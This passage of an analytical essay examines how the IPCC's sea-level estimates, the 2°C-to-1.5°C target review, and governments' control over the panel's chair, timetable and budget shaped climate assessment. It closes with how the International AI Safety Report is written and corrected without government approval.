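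Five scientists, including Susan Solomon, who had co-chaired Working Group I, replied the following January in *A closer look at the IPCC report* (Solomon, Alley and colleagues, 2008). They rejected the claim that a premature drive for consensus had led the IPCC to understate the risk, and pointed to the warnings in the summary. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2008) stood by their criticism in *Response*. They wrote that "Numbers are powerful, grabbing the readers' attention, whereas qualifications are often ignored", and observed that people often cited the 59 centimetres without any qualification.

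Solomon and colleagues have the better evidence on motive. According to the summary, the full effects of ice flow were left out because they lacked a basis in published literature. O'Reilly and her colleagues' interviewees never mentioned pressure to reach a consensus, and the researchers accept that the IPCC authors may have been right not to force one. Three of the five who signed the reply also told interviewers later that the decision was the best judgement possible at the time. However, consensus can narrow a published range even if no author feels pushed, because authors may put a quantity in the main table only when they agree on how to calculate it. Oppenheimer and colleagues were right about the effect on readers, since newspapers had already misread the range in the way they described.

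### The "least drama" thesis

If a panel also applied the first rule in the example to its lowest estimates, it would lose the most reassuring possibilities along with the most alarming. Consensus alone therefore doesn't explain a bias in one direction. Brysse and colleagues think there is such a bias and trace it to the culture of science. Scientists value restraint and objectivity, so they ask for more evidence before accepting a dramatic conclusion than a dull one. Brysse and colleagues call this "erring on the side of least drama". The climate modeller James Hansen had made a related argument about "scientific reticence" over sea level (Hansen 2007).

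Their quantitative evidence comes from comparing IPCC projections with later observations. The 2001 assessment predicted that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year on average, but between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. Summer ice in the Arctic shrank faster than the models had simulated. Permafrost holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere, yet no IPCC projection had included its release. Temperature, however, rose roughly as projected.

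They also interviewed scientists about why this might happen. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, suggested that climate scientists' best guesses were often worse than the figures they published. Neil Harris, an ozone chemist who contributed to two IPCC reports, thought the attacks on Ben Santer after the 1995 assessment had made later authors more cautious. Ozone scientists also had a cautionary example from February 1992, when NASA announced that a major ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, no hole appeared, and newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf. A NASA spokesman said it would put out no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell".

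In *Sealevelgate* (2010), the physicist Stefan Rahmstorf, an IPCC lead author who studies sea level, tried to show the asymmetry with a thought experiment. He listed choices that had lowered the IPCC's 2007 estimate. For example, the IPCC calculated the top of the range for 5.2°C of warming, although its temperature projections went up to 6.4°C, and this lowered the top by about 15 centimetres. Rahmstorf then made comparable choices in the other direction and arrived at 3 metres. He was convinced that the IPCC would never have published such a figure, though it had published the low one without hesitation.

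The evidence is weaker than it may look. Brysse and colleagues acknowledge that they examined a small share of all climate projections. The gap in sea level may also partly reflect natural variation, which the 2007 chapter estimated could have added about 1 millimetre a year to the rise between 1993 and 2003. Michael Oppenheimer co-wrote all three of the main critical papers, and Naomi Oreskes and Jessica O'Reilly each co-wrote two, so the papers don't come from independent teams.

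The IPCC has also overestimated climate change. A comparison by the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., which Brysse and colleagues cite, found that the IPCC's first assessment, in 1990, had projected more warming than occurred. The best-known example is in the 2007 report, where Working Group II wrote in its chapter on Asia that the Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if warming continued at its current rate. The date had no sound basis. It came from a report by the campaign group WWF, and the IPCC withdrew it in January 2010.

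Rahmstorf considered the sea-level range a far worse problem than the glacier date. One author had mistakenly cited an unreliable source for the glacier date, whereas a group of experts had agreed on the sea-level range after long deliberation and put it in the summary. Given this distinction, one can still defend a modest version of the thesis, that physical scientists who deliberate as a group lean towards caution, but not the claim that the IPCC as a whole plays down the danger, since a whole chapter's authors and reviewers failed to catch the alarming date.

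Curry's competing explanation for the sea-level estimates is that the 2001 authors were overconfident and their successors failed to explain what had changed. This explanation doesn't require a lasting preference for undramatic results. Even if such a preference exists, nobody knows its size, so a regulator who added a margin to every IPCC estimate would be guessing. The 2007 range is a projection for the 2090s, so comparing it with measured sea level can't settle the matter before then.

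### Four repairs and what they cost

The glacier error, more than the sea-level range, led the UN and the IPCC to ask the InterAcademy Council, an association of national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. The council's committee reported in August 2010 that the authors had not dealt adequately with reviewers' comments on the glacier passage. It recommended that review editors, who oversee the response to comments, make sure that authors answer them and reflect genuine controversies. It also recommended that authors leave a traceable account of how they reached their confidence ratings.

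These changes make unsupported claims less likely to get into a report and make judgements easier for outsiders to check, but they also give unpaid authors more paperwork. They did less to prevent omissions. The committee also recommended that authors give numerical probabilities only where they had enough evidence. That is sensible advice, but the 2007 sea-level authors could have cited it to defend what they left out.

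The IPCC already had a vocabulary for uncertainty, and revised its guidance in 2010. Authors now rate their confidence in a finding from "very low" to "very high", based on the evidence and how far experts agree. Where they can estimate a probability, they use a second scale that gives each term a numerical meaning. In the fifth assessment, in 2013, this guidance let the sea-level authors include an estimate for rapid ice flow and call the resulting range "likely". But a "likely" range can leave out up to a third of the probability. If half of that third lies above the range, the chance of a larger rise is about one in six, which is a high risk for a nuclear power station on the coast.

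Readers, including a reporter for *Science*, again mistook the top of the range for a "worst-case" limit. Church, Clark and colleagues, who had written the chapter, corrected this in a letter to the journal. They had medium confidence that a collapse of Antarctic ice would add no more than several tenths of a metre this century, but lacked the evidence to estimate the probability of particular levels above the range.

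Structured expert elicitation supplies such probabilities by asking for them. Bamber and colleagues (2019), in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, questioned 22 specialists about the ice sheets. They first tested the experts with questions whose answers were known to the organisers, then gave more weight to those who judged their own uncertainty well. That deals with the eccentric in the invented example, who can no longer set the top figure just by being the most alarmed. Combined with estimates for the other contributions, the answers gave these totals for 2100:

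| Warming by 2100 | Median rise (metres) | 5% to 95% range (metres) |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2°C | 0.69 | 0.36 to 1.26 |
| 5°C | 1.11 | 0.62 to 2.38 |

On these figures, a planner facing 5°C of warming would have to allow for a 5% chance of more than 2.38 metres of sea-level rise. But the figures are judgements, so another researcher cannot reproduce them by running a model, and they may change with the choice of experts. Experts who do well on the test questions may still misjudge how an ice sheet will behave in 2100, and those who have read the same papers can share a mistake.

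In 2021 the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report drew on this elicitation, among other evidence, and included the extreme outcome in its summary. It gave a likely rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100 under very high emissions. It also stated, with low confidence, that a rise approaching 2 metres could not be ruled out, and showed this as a separate line on the graph. It described such cases as low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes. A government can now see the possibility and plan for it before experts agree on how probable it is. But the summary now contains two upper figures with very different levels of support, and an official who dislikes the higher one can cite "low confidence" as a reason to ignore it.

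People can also exaggerate what the IPCC's estimates left out. In 2024 the UN secretariat said in a technical brief that recent studies had raised alarm among scientists that the sea could rise much further and sooner than the IPCC had assessed. Kopp, Drijfhout and colleagues (2024) replied in *UN sea-level report misinterprets already-stark IPCC assessment* that the brief misunderstood how the IPCC had presented future sea-level rise and gave an unbalanced account of the newer research. Several of them had worked on the IPCC's assessments and so were defending their own work. But Oppenheimer and O'Reilly, who had criticised the 2007 range, also signed the reply.

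## A target reopened: from 2°C to 1.5°C

No government has to reconsider a policy when the IPCC publishes a warning about sea level, but governments did agree to reconsider their target for global warming. At Cancún in 2010, the members of the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) adopted the goal of keeping warming below 2°C and agreed in the same decision to review later whether that was low enough. They carried out the review between 2013 and 2015, and in December 2015 they included 1.5°C alongside 2°C in the Paris Agreement. Small island states had been demanding 1.5°C since before the review existed, so it isn't obvious how much the science influenced the change.

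### A goal with its own review date

The 2°C figure had a looser scientific basis than its prominence suggested. Tschakert (2015), in *1.5°C or 2°C*, traces it to the economist William Nordhaus, who used it as a rule of thumb in his early cost-benefit analyses of cutting emissions in the 1970s. In 1991 researchers proposed a traffic-light scheme in which roughly 2°C separated extensive damage from major disruption to societies. In 1996 the European Union proposed 2°C as the maximum allowable warming. The UN climate convention aims to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate but specifies no temperature.

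By Tschakert's count, more than 70% of the convention's members favoured 1.5°C, among them the small island states and the least developed countries. The supporters of 2°C included the high-income countries, China and Brazil. Because the convention works by consensus, the majority could not impose its target and got a review instead. Fischlin (2016), in *A new science-policy interface*, recalls that governments accepted the 2°C goal in Cancún only on condition that they review it periodically. According to Climate Analytics' *Briefing note on the report on the Structured Expert Dialogue* (2015), heads of government had already reached an understanding on such a review in Copenhagen in 2009, which would examine the concerns of the countries that considered 1.5°C essential to their survival.

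The Cancún decision required governments to review whether the goal was adequate and to consider strengthening it, possibly to 1.5°C. They timed the first review to coincide with the IPCC's fifth assessment. Governments therefore had a mandate to reconsider the goal from the start, knew when the main evidence would arrive, and would have to deal with the result at the annual climate conference. Scientific findings usually arrive without any of these arrangements. But no rule obliged governments to change the goal if the evidence showed it was inadequate, and a few determined countries could still block a lower one.

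### Delegates question the scientists

In 2012 governments set up the structured expert dialogue, a series of question-and-answer sessions between national delegates and scientists, to provide evidence for the review. It ran from June 2013 to February 2015. According to the UNFCCC's *Report on the structured expert dialogue on the 2013–2015 review* (2015), 53 experts gave 60 presentations and another 20 joined the discussions. Thirty came from the IPCC. Others worked for bodies such as the World Health Organization, the World Bank and the International Energy Agency, or for regional organisations in the Pacific and the Caribbean. Delegates asked about 260 questions and received more than 330 answers.

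Andreas Fischlin and Zou Ji, the co-facilitators, ran the sessions and wrote the final report. They planned to limit presentations to about a third of the 34.5 hours. Fischlin admits they missed this target, but discussion still took more time than presentations. Anyone could watch the sessions by webcast.

Petra Tschakert, a geographer who had led an IPCC chapter on livelihoods and poverty, answered questions at the session in Lima in December 2014. She noticed that most delegates already knew the IPCC's text well. Several began their questions with "On page x of chapter y, you state z. Can you confirm that?" They wanted the finding on the convention's own record. Singapore's delegate, for instance, asked a question meant to establish that some risks were already catastrophic in the delegate's region, although the IPCC rated them only moderate for the whole world.

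Delegates had reason to want this record, because twice that year they had failed to get 1.5°C into an IPCC summary. In Yokohama in March, the draft "burning embers" diagram had lines across it at 2°C and 4°C. St Lucia asked for another at 1.5°C, with support from Tuvalu, Mali, France, Germany and others. Opponents called this policy-prescriptive. The authors and several governments offered lines at every half-degree, but that failed too, and the published diagram has no lines. In October, governments could not agree whether the synthesis report's box on the convention's objective should mention 1.5°C, and the whole box was dropped.

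The dialogue did not require governments to approve text line by line. A delegate could draw attention to a finding in the chapters as long as one author was willing to confirm it, and the two facilitators decided how to summarise the exchange.

The questions also revealed how little research there was on 1.5°C. The IPCC's impact specialists had assessed risks at 2°C and 4°C, and its physical scientists had organised their projections by emissions scenario instead of by temperature. When delegates pressed for the consequences of 1.5°C, the experts had to use substitutes, such as treating the risks expected in the 2030s as a rough guide or counting steps on the IPCC's scale of risk, where one step might be from "very low" to "low". For each key risk, they estimated that going from 1.5°C to 2°C would add half a step on average. This was weak evidence for a target that would require every country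 to cut emissions much faster.

### A guardrail becomes a defence line

In their report, completed in May 2015, Fischlin and Zou rejected the idea of 2°C as a "guardrail" up to which warming is safe. They instead called it "a defence line that needs to be stringently defended" and added that less warming would be preferable.

The world had warmed by about 0.85°C, and experts had described impacts that were already more than many people could adapt to, so 2°C could not be the point at which harm began. At 2°C, the Arctic's summer sea ice, the world's coral reefs and many poor people with little capacity to adapt would be at high risk. The experts added that science alone could not determine which impacts were "dangerous", because that depends on how much harm people are willing to accept.

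The facilitators were more cautious about 1.5°C. Experts thought that up to half of coral reefs might survive at that level, that sea-level rise might stay below a metre, and that most species could move fast enough to keep up with the changing climate. But the facilitators wrote that the science was "less robust" than for 2°C. A limit of 1.5°C would also cost more and depend more on removing carbon dioxide from the air, which might take land from food production. They suggested that governments could, as a precaution, aim as far below 2°C as possible, but they did not recommend replacing the 2°C limit with 1.5°C.

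### From Bonn to Paris

Governments discussed the report in Bonn in June. *Is the 1.5C global warming goal politically possible?* (Yeo, 2015) reports that two weeks of talks produced two short sentences, which acknowledged that the report existed and put off further discussion until Paris. Saudi Arabia led the opposition, with support from China and India. The Saudi delegation raised procedural objections, including one about the legal status of paper and digital documents. Saudi Arabia and China also had the words "final and factual" removed from the official description of the report. Climate Action Network's *Remember the Science* (2015) adds that Saudi Arabia and others sidelined an agreement to pass the conclusions to the group drafting the new treaty.

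Yeo thought it unlikely that governments would lower the target in Paris. Fischlin himself advised the supporters of 1.5°C not to push too hard, "because otherwise they lose it forever". Six months later, Article 2 of the Paris Agreement committed governments to holding warming "well below 2°C" and pursuing efforts to limit it to 1.5°C.

The facilitators had proposed a buffer zone beneath the defence line in their final message, using the phrase "well below 2 °C". Fischlin writes that their report served as a basis for the Paris negotiations. He has an obvious interest in thinking so, and negotiators could have found such a common phrase elsewhere. Still, the treaty's wording is close to the report's proposal for a firm upper limit and an effort to stay as far beneath it as possible.

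### What the science gave the island states

Most scholars who have studied the 1.5°C figure trace it mainly to politics. Cointe and Guillemot (2023), in *A history of the 1.5°C target*, find its origin in the negotiations and describe the IPCC as endorsing a "policy-driven target" afterwards. RIFS (2025), a research institute in Potsdam, likewise says the target has a scientific basis but is "even more so" a product of politics. Roger Pielke Jr., in *The 1.5 Degree Temperature Target is a Dead Man Walking*, more bluntly attributes it to realpolitik. On his account, as climate policy moved from limits on carbon dioxide concentration to limits on temperature, a proposed limit of 350 parts per million became 1.5°C, although researchers had hardly studied the 350 limit.

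They are right about the number, because the experts in the dialogue could say little about 1.5°C in particular. The experts' main argument, that less warming means less harm, applied equally to the 1°C limit that Bolivia had wanted in Copenhagen.

However, the island states and their allies had made the same demand in 2009 and 2010 and had come away with only a review. At that time, their opponents could present 2°C as the scientific choice. The Cancún decision described deep cuts in emissions as "required according to science" and cited the IPCC's fourth assessment beside the 2°C goal. After the dialogue, a government could still defend 2°C as cheaper or more realistic than 1.5°C, but it could no longer claim the IPCC's authority for calling it safe. Rueanna Haynes, who negotiated for the island states in Bonn, took the dialogue to have shown that 2°C was inadequate and wanted a decision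 that reflected this. She could make that case more easily with a UN document to cite than by appealing only to the island states' survival.

The resistance in Bonn suggests that opponents also thought the document mattered. This is weak evidence, though, because Saudi Arabia had been contesting climate texts since Madrid, whether or not they were important.

Money may have mattered more than any of this. Tschakert suspected that governments cared about the number partly because of "loss and damage", the harm that poor countries can't avoid by adapting and for which they want compensation. If the world crossed an agreed limit of 1.5°C, poor countries could claim more and sooner. The decision that accompanied the Paris treaty stated that the treaty's article on loss and damage provided no basis for liability or compensation, which made the lower limit less risky for rich countries to accept.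 The treaty also let each country choose its own emissions pledge, so a government could sign up to "pursuing efforts" towards 1.5°C without agreeing to any particular cut.

Tschakert concluded that the dispute was no longer about scientific validity and that more studies would not resolve it, because the parties disagreed over values, responsibility and who should pay. Livingston (2018), whose thesis *Climate Science for Policy?* includes the dialogue among its cases, doubts that anyone can cleanly separate the scientific from the political influence. The two are hard to separate in the review because the coalition secured it through bargaining and then used what the scientists said there. The coalition probably put 1.5°C into the treaty, and the dialogue probably made it harder to keep 2°C as the only target. There is no comparable negotiation without a review, so nobody can say whether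 the coalition would have succeeded anyway.

### The special report on 1.5°C

In Paris, governments also asked the IPCC for a special report on what 1.5°C of warming would mean. They had already chosen the number. According to the historian of science Hélène Guillemot, quoted in CICERO's *Introducing 1.5*, the IPCC authors had few studies and a tight deadline, they could expect close political scrutiny, and many researchers found it problematic to work on the target at all.

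The IPCC published the report in October 2018. It included these comparisons:

| | Warming of 1.5°C | Warming of 2°C |
|---|---:|---:|
| Further loss of coral reefs | 70% to 90% | More than 99% |
| Arctic summers free of sea ice | About one a century | At least one a decade |
| Rise in sea level by 2100 | 0.26 to 0.77 metres | About 0.1 metres more |
| Insect species losing over half their range | 6% | 18% |
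| Cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2030, from 2010 | About 45% | About 25% |
| Net zero carbon dioxide emissions | Around 2050 | Around 2070 |

The last two rows describe typical routes to each limit, and the rest describe effects of the warming itself. Three years earlier, the experts could show a difference of only half a step on a scale of risk. A political decision had created a demand for evidence, which scientists had partly met. *Taking science by surprise* (Livingston and Rummukainen, 2020) uses the episode to examine the IPCC's role in organising research, which scholars had studied less than its influence on policy.

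Some of the new evidence also made 1.5°C look more dangerous. In the dialogue, experts had hoped that half the world's reefs might survive at that level, but in the special report the IPCC expected most of them to be lost. IFLScience reported that the IPCC had found the 2°C limit "too lax". The IPCC had left the choice of limit to governments, but its comparison made 2°C look hard to defend.

### "Welcome" or "note"

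Nearly all the countries at the climate conference in Katowice, Poland, that December wanted to "welcome" the report. Four of them, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait, would only "take note" of it, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2018). *200 countries in climate summit 'welcome' scientific report* quotes the US State Department as saying that welcoming the report would "denote endorsement" of it. According to Carbon Brief's *COP24*, countries vulnerable to climate change were so angry at the weaker wording that they invoked a rule postponing the matter.

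EcoWatch's *U.S. Joins Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait in Blocking Crucial Climate Report* reports that Haynes, now speaking for St Kitts and Nevis, called it ludicrous that "we can't welcome the report", which governments had themselves commissioned. A week later the full conference welcomed only the report's "timely completion", which committed nobody to its contents. The review had helped the island states change the treaty's goal, but any country could still block a collective response to the next finding.

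Emissions policy did not shift to 1.5°C either. In June 2015, the 40 countries that had already submitted pledges were aiming at 2°C. An article in The Conversation notes that leaders at the 2022 UN climate summit in Egypt kept the 1.5°C target but achieved little to put the world on track to meet it. The climate scientist Joeri Rogelj thinks the target should stand even if the world overshoots it, because governments would then need to bring the temperature back down. But Rogelj (2024) concedes that the window for staying below 1.5°C has "all but closed" because governments have done too little.

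Companies found the 1.5°C target easier to adopt. Apple, Google and the oil company Saudi Aramco all claim to be bringing their operations into line with it, according to *1.5 Degrees Was Never the End of the World*. If the world's largest oil company can make that claim, the target evidently places few limits on the companies that adopt it.

### Whether the framing changed

Moving the target from 2°C to 1.5°C changed only a number, which is the smallest kind of revision. Fischlin and Zou had proposed a larger one when they argued that no amount of further warming was safe. The Paris wording partly reflects this, since "well below" and "pursuing efforts" make sense only if every tenth of a degree matters. But some people soon treated 1.5°C as they had treated 2°C, as a line that the world either holds or loses. RNZ's *Beyond 1.5* (2025) shows, for example, how activists sprayed "1.5 is dead"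 over Charles Darwin's grave in Westminster Abbey.

Governments did not reconsider measuring the danger by the planet's average temperature, although some participants in the dialogue had questioned it. Experts warned that a temperature limit could miss ocean acidification and the slow response of sea level to warming, and Brazil's delegate asked whether temperature was the only measure available. Tschakert wanted to monitor when people in particular places begin to find the effects on their livelihoods unacceptable, because no one experiences the global average. The facilitators kept the temperature limit, arguing that adding other limits would only strengthen the case for cutting emissions.

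That answer was reasonable for climate change, where most measures of the danger lead to the same remedy, but it would be a poor one for AI, where dangers from training runs and from agents require different rules. The Cancún clause was also better suited to changing the number than the measure. It asked whether the goal was adequate, but the only alternative it named was a lower temperature, and most of the later argument was about how low to set it.

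## Who controls the assessors: the IPCC's leadership, timetable and money

The review that reopened the 2°C target worked partly because the IPCC's fifth assessment came out in time for it. The Paris Agreement set up a successor, the global stocktake, in which countries assess their progress towards the treaty's goals every five years. The second stocktake ends in November 2028, but two of the three main reports of the IPCC's seventh assessment may not be out by then.

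Governments elect the IPCC's chair, agree its timetable and fund it, and critics have accused some governments of using each of these powers against the panel. Delaying an assessment can weaken it even if its text stays the same.

### The 2002 election

Robert Watson, an atmospheric chemist who worked at the World Bank, became chair of the IPCC in 1997 and spoke bluntly about the need to cut emissions. On 6 February 2001, less than three weeks after George W. Bush took office, the ExxonMobil lobbyist Randy Randol asked the White House in a memo, "Can Watson be replaced now at the request of the U.S.?" The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, obtained the memo under freedom-of-information law and released it in April 2002. That month the Bush administration declined to back Watson for a second term and supported India's candidate, Rajendra Pachauri. The IPCC's members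 elected Pachauri by 76 votes to 49.

The memo is good evidence that an oil company wanted Watson replaced and had access to the White House, but it is weaker evidence about why 76 governments voted for his opponent, Pachauri. Both previous chairs, Bert Bolin of Sweden and Watson himself, had come from rich countries, and many developing countries wanted a chair from the developing world. At least 14 of Pachauri's supporters would have had to switch to Watson to reverse the result. American lobbying might have moved that many, and even without lobbying, a sitting chair whose own government has dropped him is a weak candidate. But both explanations could be true, since the United States could have supported Pachauri for a different reason than most of his other voters did.

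If replacing Watson with Pachauri was meant to make the IPCC quieter, it failed. Al Gore, the former US vice-president, dismissed Pachauri as the "let's drag our feet" candidate, but Pachauri became about as outspoken as Watson. In 2001, under Watson, the IPCC had judged it "likely" that greenhouse gases had caused most of the warming of the previous 50 years. In 2007, under Pachauri, it raised this to "very likely". The chair runs the meetings and speaks for the organisation, but hundreds of authors write the chapters, so changing the chair is an unreliable way to change the findings.

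### Six meetings without a timetable

The IPCC's cycle is about two years longer than the stocktake's, and an IPCC task group looked for a way to align them. According to Bomzan, the options included a five-year cycle, a ten-year cycle with an update halfway through, and special reports written for each stocktake. The group finished in 2020 without finding a solution governments could accept.

Agreeing publication dates used to take "a matter of minutes", as Robert Vautard, a co-chair of Working Group I, told Reuters. For the seventh assessment, governments failed at six meetings in a row, beginning in Istanbul in January 2024 and ending in Addis Ababa in October 2026. In Addis Ababa they got as far as reducing the possible timetables to four, which Bomzan lists:

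| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

The date of the physical science report differs by only a month between the timetable options. Governments disagree about the timing of the reports on who suffers from climate change and how to cut emissions, which are also the subjects closest to questions of money and responsibility.

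The stocktake's technical phase, in which experts and delegates review the evidence, ends in June 2028. Under all four options, only the physical science report would be out by then. Antigua and Barbuda had proposed finishing all three reports by April 2028, but that timetable was not on the final list. Options 1 and 4 would still give ministers all three reports before they conclude the stocktake in November.

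Saudi Arabia, India, Russia, Iran, Iraq, Algeria, Syria and Belarus wanted the second and third reports in 2029, according to Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (2026). India said it was concerned about whether scientists from developing countries could participate meaningfully. Saudi Arabia complained of overlapping reviews and of approval sessions packed too closely together for governments with few staff. Russia argued that tying the science to a negotiation threatened the IPCC's independence. Kenya, supported by China, also asked for more time, and for more resources to help scientists from developing countries contribute.

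The European Union, small island states, the least developed countries and much of Latin America took the other side. ETV Bharat's *IPCC Urges End To Deadlock Over Climate Science Reports* (2026) reports that ministers from 35 countries, mostly European states and small islands, signed a letter criticising "those whose entrenched interests are at odds with reducing greenhouse gases". They warned against separating UN climate policy from the evidence meant to inform it.

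The case for delay has some merit. The IPCC chose its authors only in August 2025, which leaves them less than three years under the earlier timetables. Some scientists from poorer countries struggle to get time off from their regular jobs for the unpaid work, or to publish research early enough for the IPCC to consider it. The accusation of protecting oil exports is less plausible for Kenya, which is not a major oil producer.

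The least developed countries have some of the smallest delegations and research budgets, yet they wanted the reports sooner. Zambia argued that the IPCC could meet the 2028 date and still include developing countries if it avoided overlapping reviews and gave those countries more support. Guinea, Tanzania and the Democratic Republic of Congo took similar positions. Raman Sukumar, an Indian ecologist and vice-chair of Working Group II, thinks developing countries would benefit from having the adaptation report before the 2028 summit, according to Hindustan Times' *Ahead of COP31, an impasse over when the next big climate warning*. Antigua and Barbuda pointed out that the proposed cycle of about six and a half years was no shorter than the previous two, as Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is unprecedented in IPCC history* reports. Wider participation is needed, but that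 alone does not require a delay until 2029.

The IPCC decides by consensus where it can, so governments that want a later date can get one by continuing to disagree. Each postponement also leaves the authors less time before the stocktake, which strengthens the case that the early dates are too rushed. In April 2026 the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, said that all three reports could appear by the end of 2028 only if governments agreed a timetable by the end of 2026, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). In December governments put off the decision until a meeting in Singapore in March 2027. If Skea was right, the three reports can no longer all appear by the end of 2028, and the countries that wanted a delay have got one without a vote.

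Negotiators at the stocktake would then have a new assessment of the physical climate, but their assessments of impacts and mitigation would date from 2022. Those reports predate 2024, the first calendar year in which the global temperature averaged more than 1.5°C above its pre-industrial level. Governments would have to discuss how to bring temperatures back down without the IPCC's new assessment of how to do it.

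### The American exit

In early 2024, people familiar with the talks told Hindustan Times that the United States was leading the developed countries' push for a shorter timetable. A year later, under President Trump, it stayed away from the IPCC's meeting in Hangzhou, according to Dawn's *Nations fail to break deadlock on UN climate report timing*. The administration reportedly withdrew federal scientists as well as officials, according to Business Standard's *IPCC gathers in China to draft outlines of seventh assessment report*. Katherine Calvin, NASA's chief scientist, who co-chaired Working Group III, was among those who did not travel.

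NASA also ended its contract for that group's technical support unit, the small staff that organises authors' meetings and tracks drafts and review comments. In January 2026 Trump ordered the United States out of 66 international organisations, including the IPCC, and in February his government opposed the appointment of the UN's AI panel.

Governments had already failed twice to agree on dates while the United States was taking part, so its withdrawal did not cause the deadlock. But it deprived the countries that wanted early reports of a powerful ally.

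The IPCC also lost its biggest funder. Hindustan Times reports that the United States had given an average of $1.7 million a year under President Biden. By October 2026 contributions were 3.5 million Swiss francs, which Skea said put the completion of the assessment at risk. He wanted more than 5.8 million a year, a sharp cut in spending, or some of each. The American money would not have closed that gap of 2.3 million even if a dollar were worth a franc, and the IPCC has run growing deficits since 2024, before Trump returned to office. Other governments could have covered the loss cheaply, since the whole budget they agreed for 2027 is about 10 million francs, according to Boursorama's *Climat : un budget pour le Giec mais toujours pas d'accord*.

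The dispute over dates made the shortage harder to fix. The cost of an assessment depends partly on when its reports appear, and India, Iraq, Syria, Burkina Faso and Tunisia objected in Addis Ababa to discussing the budget before the timetable. A French diplomatic source told AFP that the countries seeking a delay tried to pass a "partial budget" at the resumed session in December, which would have restricted the IPCC's work. The source said they gave up when countries from five continents opposed them and China sided with the majority. France had taken a side in the dispute, so the source's account may not be neutral.

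The IPCC announced that the deal would let work continue on all its planned reports. According to Carbon Brief, Vautard called the announcement "optimistic", even "misleading", because the work would go on "under very difficult conditions".

The deadlock also hurt the developing countries on whose behalf others were asking for more time. Delegates had discussed paying for two representatives from each developing country instead of one, which the secretariat estimated could raise the cost of completing the assessment by up to a quarter. According to UA.News' *IPCC scientists will continue work on reports despite deadlock*, the proposal lapsed because governments had not agreed on a budget or a timetable. The meeting also overran, and some delegates from developing countries and small islands had to leave to catch their flights before the talks ended.

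The effect on authorship has been smaller. Observer organisations as well as governments can nominate IPCC authors. In 2025 the American Geophysical Union, a scientific society, and a group of universities formed an alliance to nominate Americans when the US government would not. The IPCC chose 664 authors. Just over half of the lead authors and editors come from developing countries or economies in transition.

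The effect on output is harder to judge. In the autumn of 2026, Working Groups I and II were preparing for the review of their first drafts, while Working Group III, which had lost its American support, was still finishing its first draft. Its report had always been due last, though, so this is not clear evidence of damage. A special report on cities, the first of the cycle, is due to go before governments in Singapore in March 2027, according to Europa Press' *El IPCC sigue sin acordar el calendario de trabajo*.

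### What independence protected

Authors kept writing while governments argued, and nearly 120 of them signed an open letter after the Addis Ababa meeting promising to carry on. The IPCC does not pay its authors, so a government cannot cut off their salaries by ending its contributions to the panel. The authors also come from so many countries that losing one delegation leaves most of each chapter team in place. But they still need their employers' permission to take part, and the Trump administration could keep federal scientists at home because it employed them. The authors' meetings also still need a travel budget.

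Other safeguards protect the text. Experts and governments review each report in three rounds (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025*, 2025). The IPCC publishes their comments with the authors' replies, so a government that wants a chapter changed has to ask in writing, and anyone can later check how the authors responded. There is no sign that the dispute over dates has altered the draft chapters' content.

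Since the 2010 review of its procedures, the IPCC has had a conflict-of-interest policy that requires authors and office-holders to disclose interests that could affect their work. The policy does not cover government delegates. A delegate from an oil-exporting country can argue for delaying a report on cutting emissions without declaring an interest, because defending national interests is a delegate's job. The plenary that sets the policy is made up of the governments that send these delegates, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, so it is unlikely to extend the policy to them.

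These protections don't cover the steps of an assessment that require governments to act. The letter's signatories warned that a report could not serve its purpose if it was published after the decisions it was meant to inform. They could finish every chapter by the summer of 2028 and publish the material in journals, but it would not be an IPCC report until a plenary accepted it, and governments decide when that plenary meets.

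## The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report can be published without any government's approval. Three editions came out in less than two years, while the IPCC's member states were failing to agree on a timetable. The differences between those editions are the best evidence so far of how an AI panel handles new findings when governments can't delay publication.

### From Bletchley to Delhi

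In November 2023 the British government held the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the countries present agreed to support a scientific report on advanced AI. An interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), came out six months later, for a second summit in Seoul. The 75 experts who contributed covered only general-purpose AI, partly because they had so little time, and left military uses to other forums.

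The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) came out in January 2025, shortly before a summit in Paris. Its 96 experts had finished writing on 5 December 2024. Between then and publication, OpenAI announced early test results for a new model, o3, including a breakthrough on an abstract-reasoning test that Bengio and many others had thought out of reach. Bengio added a note under his own name, warning that AI had gained capabilities since the experts wrote their risk assessments.

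This correction was quick and needed no government's consent. But readers had only Bengio's judgement of what the results meant, and he could say little beyond the test scores because OpenAI had not yet released the model.

By October 2025, Bengio thought the field was moving too quickly for a yearly publication, so he began issuing shorter Key Updates. The first, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, 2025), covered models that reason step by step and work alone for longer. A second update followed before Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the next full edition in February 2026, ahead of a summit in Delhi. More than 100 experts contributed to the report.

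### Who has the last word

Bengio has ultimate responsibility for the text, and the writers he leads have full discretion over it. More than 30 writers worked on the 2026 edition, under two lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl. Outside specialists comment on early drafts. A fuller draft then goes to senior researchers, companies, civil society organisations, and an advisory panel nominated by governments and international organisations. The writers adopt comments "where appropriate". Bengio and colleagues describe the panel's contribution as "technical feedback only".

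The report's findings can still reach governments through the panel. Some members are university researchers, but Bengio's 2025 list also includes officials from the US Department of Commerce, Singapore's media and technology regulator, and the European AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules on general-purpose AI. These officials read the findings before their colleagues do and can object to them, but unlike the delegates in Berlin, they can't delete sentences.

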